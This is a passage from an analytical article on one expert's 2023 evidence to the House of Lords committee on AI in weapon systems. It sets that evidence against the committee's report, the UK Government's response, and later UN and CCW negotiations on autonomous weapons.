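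Neither his principles nor the published summaries of the discussion with Schwarz answer these questions. Walker comes closest when he notes that forces need a process for continually setting the right standard as conditions change, because a single fixed standard would be fragile. He does not develop the idea or reconcile it with a uniform legal requirement. The two could be compatible if the law prescribed the process, such as who must approve a weapon for a given area and on what evidence, and left the result to each case. Verification would remain difficult, because an inspector examining a drone cannot easily tell whether a person approved its last attack.

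The reviewers also say that Walker lacks the legal analysis needed to show that existing humanitarian law is insufficient. He argued in his thesis that unsupervised weapons would struggle to comply with the laws of armed conflict, but this does not establish a need for new law. If a weapon cannot tell civilians from combatants, existing law already forbids using it where that distinction matters. Walker could reply that armies may field such weapons anyway and that a clear rule in advance would be easier to enforce than a judgement after each attack. He would still have to address Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. He could point to gaps in this requirement, since the United States has never ratified the protocol and governments conduct their own reviews, mostly in private.

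## Evidence to the House of Lords in 2023 and what followed

In their review, Hamilton and Wood asked which law or treaty would contain Walker's requirement for human control. Walker had partly answered this three years earlier, when he told a House of Lords committee that the rules should be international and that states should perhaps negotiate them through the UN General Assembly.

### The committee and its witnesses

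The committee was set up to examine the use of artificial intelligence in weapon systems. It was a special inquiry committee, which the Lords appoints to study one subject, report and then disband. Computer Weekly dates its creation to 31 January 2023, and Drone Wars' *Proceed with caution* (2023) credits the idea to Lord Clement-Jones, who became a member. Lord Lisvane chaired it. Members also included Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, and Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former head of the armed forces.

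Walker appeared on 8 June, in the eighth evidence session, and answered Questions 109 to 119 with Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Lisvane thanked them at the end for contributing "within cruel time constraints", and several of Walker's answers are only a few sentences long, so it would be unwise to rely too heavily on his exact wording. He was one of 35 witnesses who gave oral evidence, and there were also nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars.

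There is no record of how Walker came to be invited. The witness list identifies him by his Buckingham post, and nobody in the session mentioned who had proposed him or why. UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems* (2023) lists the inquiry's papers as the final report, a letter from a defence minister and notes on visits to Cambridge and Scotland, none of which is about how the committee chose its witnesses.

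### Responsibility, duties and limits

Lord Grocott began by saying that states could hardly reach an agreement about these weapons without defining them. Walker gave the definition from his thesis and quickly turned to his concern about the commander's agency. He spoke of a "profusion" of agency among the parts of a weapon and a resulting "dilution" of the commander's own.

Moyes described much the same problem in legal terms. The laws of armed conflict place duties on people, and users who cannot predict what a weapon will do cannot judge whether an attack would be proportionate and are harder to hold to account for the result. Sharkey's main concern was the delegation of the decision to kill. His example was MANTIS, a German system that shoots down mortar shells. He had read in the manufacturer's small print that it could also work out where a shell had come from. He accepted the defensive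 use but objected to automatic fire at the mortar, because nobody would have checked whether it was in a village.

Walker's concern with agency leads to the same answer. A commander who switches on the defensive mode knows that the weapon will fire at incoming shells, but does not know what surrounds a mortar the enemy has not yet fired. The two approaches differ more over weapons that people understand well, because Sharkey would still object to delegating a killing even if the commander could predict the outcome, while Walker's objection would be much weaker.

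The witnesses found it harder to say which existing weapons they would ban, and Walker named none. Moyes could think of no clear case of a weapon in use that nobody could control. He considered the HAROP a borderline case. It is a munition that flies over an area looking for targets that match a stored profile. Sharkey mentioned the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which was apparently fully autonomous, but said there was no real evidence yet for its reported tests.

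When Lord Sarfraz asked whether AI might make landmines safer, Walker said the subject was not his "bailiwick". Moyes answered that the states which banned anti-personnel mines had considered and rejected that kind of argument. He wanted a similar ban on weapons that automatically target people, because whether someone is a lawful target depends on the situation and not on how they look to a sensor. Walker did not endorse such a ban during the session, which is the largest difference between his evidence and Moyes's.

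Their views were closer on the duties of commanders. The Bishop of Coventry asked whether the existing law needed anything more than interpretation. Moyes proposed requiring users to understand what will trigger an attack and to be able to limit how long and over what area the weapon operates. Walker added that, as well as constraints, the rules should contain "positive obligations", such as a duty on the field commander to know what is happening at the target end.

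Moyes's duty to understand the weapon was already a positive one, but Walker's example would require more. A commander can learn how a weapon works weeks before using it, but needs recent information to know what is happening around a target. Walker did not say how recent it must be. If it had to be live, using a drone that sends nothing back would be unlawful unless a second drone or a person was watching the target. If an hour-old photograph were enough, the duty would add little protection in a busy street.

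Lord Triesman then asked how to write rules that new technology would not overtake. All three witnesses wanted to base them on people rather than on particular kinds of computer. Sharkey would focus on those who will be "subject to these systems". Walker agreed about focusing on the "end user", but went on to describe the person using the weapon. He wanted meaningful human control together with limits on target, duration and space, and thought that "the technology noise" underneath would matter less with those in place.

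The limits on duration and space depend on each other. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour can reach any point within about 17 kilometres in ten minutes, an area of about 870 square kilometres. In an hour it can reach any point within 100 kilometres, an area 36 times as large. Moyes said he worried about weapons like the HAROP because users find it harder to predict what a weapon will meet as the area and time increase.

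Walker's limit on targets was stricter than anything Moyes proposed. "It is one target," he said. "It is not a rolling target." Taken literally, this would rule out a ship's defences against several missiles at once, which Moyes accepted. Walker probably meant that a weapon should not move from one target to another without a new human decision, but he did not say whether he would make an exception for defensive systems.

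### Advice on British policy

Lord Clement-Jones asked how far the UK was leading the international talks. Sharkey said the UK tended to follow the United States, and he often saw the two delegations "huddled in a corner". Moyes praised the civil servants but saw no political leadership. He expected a resolution at the General Assembly in October 2023 that would invite the Secretary-General to consult all states, and he called British support for it a concrete test.

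Walker agreed and said he could be more outspoken. He argued that it was not in Britain's interests to leave international law and norms to others, and that Russia was deciding the ambition, scope and pace of the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). He recommended that the UK support the October resolution, take more of a lead, and "perhaps" move the negotiations from the CCW to the General Assembly. The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, whereas the General Assembly decides by vote.

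Walker supported this with his own experience of the CCW. He told the committee that he first went there after Human Rights Watch published its "killer robots" report in 2012, "so that is 11 years ago". The 11 years fit the date of the report, but he could have first gone to Geneva at any time after it. The CCW did not begin its talks on autonomous weapons until 2014, so if he went for those talks, he had at most nine years' experience of them in June 2023.

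Lord Sarfraz also asked whether Britain might regulate itself "out of business". Walker thought this would be less of a problem if states first agreed a broad framework, because companies could keep developing technology within it. All three witnesses put international rules before domestic ones, and Moyes predicted an international legal instrument within three to five years.

Baroness Hodgson finished by asking each witness for a single recommendation to the Government. Moyes said it should join the October resolution, and Sharkey said it should accept the need to prohibit very dangerous autonomous weapons. Walker replied, "I would listen to Richard Moyes." Walker was a director of Moyes's organisation at the time, so his support for Moyes was not independent.

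### The report and the Government's reply

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. In its summary, *Aspiration vs reality* (UK Parliament, 2023), the committee said it wanted the Government to ensure human control at every stage of a weapon's life, particularly when the weapon selects and attacks targets. It also called for swift agreement on an international instrument to prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the law, but left open whether this should be a binding treaty.

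Some of this resembles Walker's evidence, though the summary names no witnesses. The committee thought that the right level of control would depend partly on when, where and for how long a force deploys a weapon, which is close to the limits on duration and space that Walker proposed. Moyes had proposed the same limits in the same session, at greater length. The committee also asked for proof that Britain could properly review weapons that go on learning after deployment. Walker had raised that problem in his technical answer to Question 113, and Moyes had raised it before him.

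The committee went against Walker's advice and told the Government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons "without further delay". By the committee's definition, a weapon is fully autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can find targets, choose among them and use lethal force against them with no more input from an operator. This is much closer to the American wording that Sharkey had recommended.

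In its February 2024 reply, *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*, the UK Government refused to adopt any definition of autonomous weapons. It argued that campaigners would treat an official definition as the starting point for a ban. It said a ban would threaten British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine, and feared that a ban might even cover weapons whose users had switched off the autonomous functions.

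The Government accepted meaningful human control and agreed that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. It would provide that control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which could allow more autonomy for a fast air-defence system at sea than for a weapon in a crowded city. The people involved would include many who never deploy the weapon, such as those who test it, set policy for it or investigate afterwards.

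Walker had warned about something very similar. The Government treats the many people who influence a weapon as part of how it keeps control, but in his account a commander can lose control because so many other people and components affect what the weapon does. The Government's answer is that training, testing and the chain of command will ensure that commanders understand the weapon's capabilities and limits. That is reasonable for a weapon that behaves in service as it did in tests, but it does not commit the Government to Walker's stronger demand that the commander should know what is happening around the target.

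Britain and the witnesses disagreed more about international law. The Government said that existing humanitarian law was enough and that the CCW's expert group was the most appropriate place for negotiations, so it rejected the change of forum that Walker had suggested. The UK had co-sponsored draft articles there on weapons that cannot be used lawfully in March 2023, before Walker gave evidence, so it is a little unfair to describe Britain as passive. Moyes had described the disagreement well when he told the committee that his ideas were not "a million miles away" from those of British officials, and that they differed mainly over the need for international rules.

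When the House of Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, Lord Lisvane gave the Government's reply "two cheers", regretting that the Government would not commit to an international instrument or a definition. Lord Browne supported him on the definition and cited two other witnesses, Stuart Russell and Professor Taddeo. The minister repeated the promise of context-appropriate human involvement and "therefore" of meaningful human control (House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024).

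Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a committee member who had been at the June session, said he did not understand why the committee had heard so many people from Stop Killer Robots. Lord Houghton complained of witnesses who turned "a practical problem of battlefield management" into an ethical one. He named nobody, and the complaint does not fit Walker very well, since Walker spoke mostly about data, software and command. Houghton thought the need to preserve human agency was perhaps the committee's most important finding. He said military professionals had confirmed the committee's understanding that people would nearly always decide on lethal force where law or ethics was at stake.

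### From the General Assembly to Geneva

The UN's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which Moyes had predicted, came in November 2023. A member of the committee told the House of Lords in the April debate that the UK had supported it. Moyes and Walker had recommended this, but nothing shows that their evidence influenced the decision. The committee had not yet reported, and Moyes had expected a text open enough for the UK to support easily. The Government did not mention the resolution when it listed its international efforts on these weapons in its reply.

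Support in the General Assembly has remained broad. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the total for October 2026, but the total does not show how the UK voted. The negotiations stayed in Geneva.

On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries at the UN agreed a text that defines lethal autonomous weapon systems. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The agreement supports Grocott's view that states have to settle what they are talking about. It also makes Walker's advice not to get hung up on definitions seem more useful to commanders than to diplomats.

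The members of the CCW met again in November and agreed on the 21st to develop new rules within two years, without deciding whether the rules would be legally binding. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. If the negotiators need the full two years, they will finish a few months after the latest date in Moyes's forecast, and possibly without the legal instrument he expected.

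The meeting supported much of Walker's complaint about Russia. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal sessions, and diplomats spent hours of the last night on a few words. All 128 parties had to agree, which gave Russia considerable power over the result. But American and Israeli opposition to binding rules suggests that Russia was not the only obstacle. In 2023 Walker had questioned whether staying close to the United States served British interests, but he did not blame the United States for the slow pace of the talks.

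Like Walker in 2023, some observers and former military officers now want states to consider a process outside the CCW. Moving the talks to the General Assembly would take away Russia's veto, but a treaty negotiated there would still bind only the states that joined it. States used the General Assembly to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons in 2017, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The countries that build most autonomous weapons could likewise stay out of a treaty on them, though it might still influence those countries by making the weapons less acceptable.
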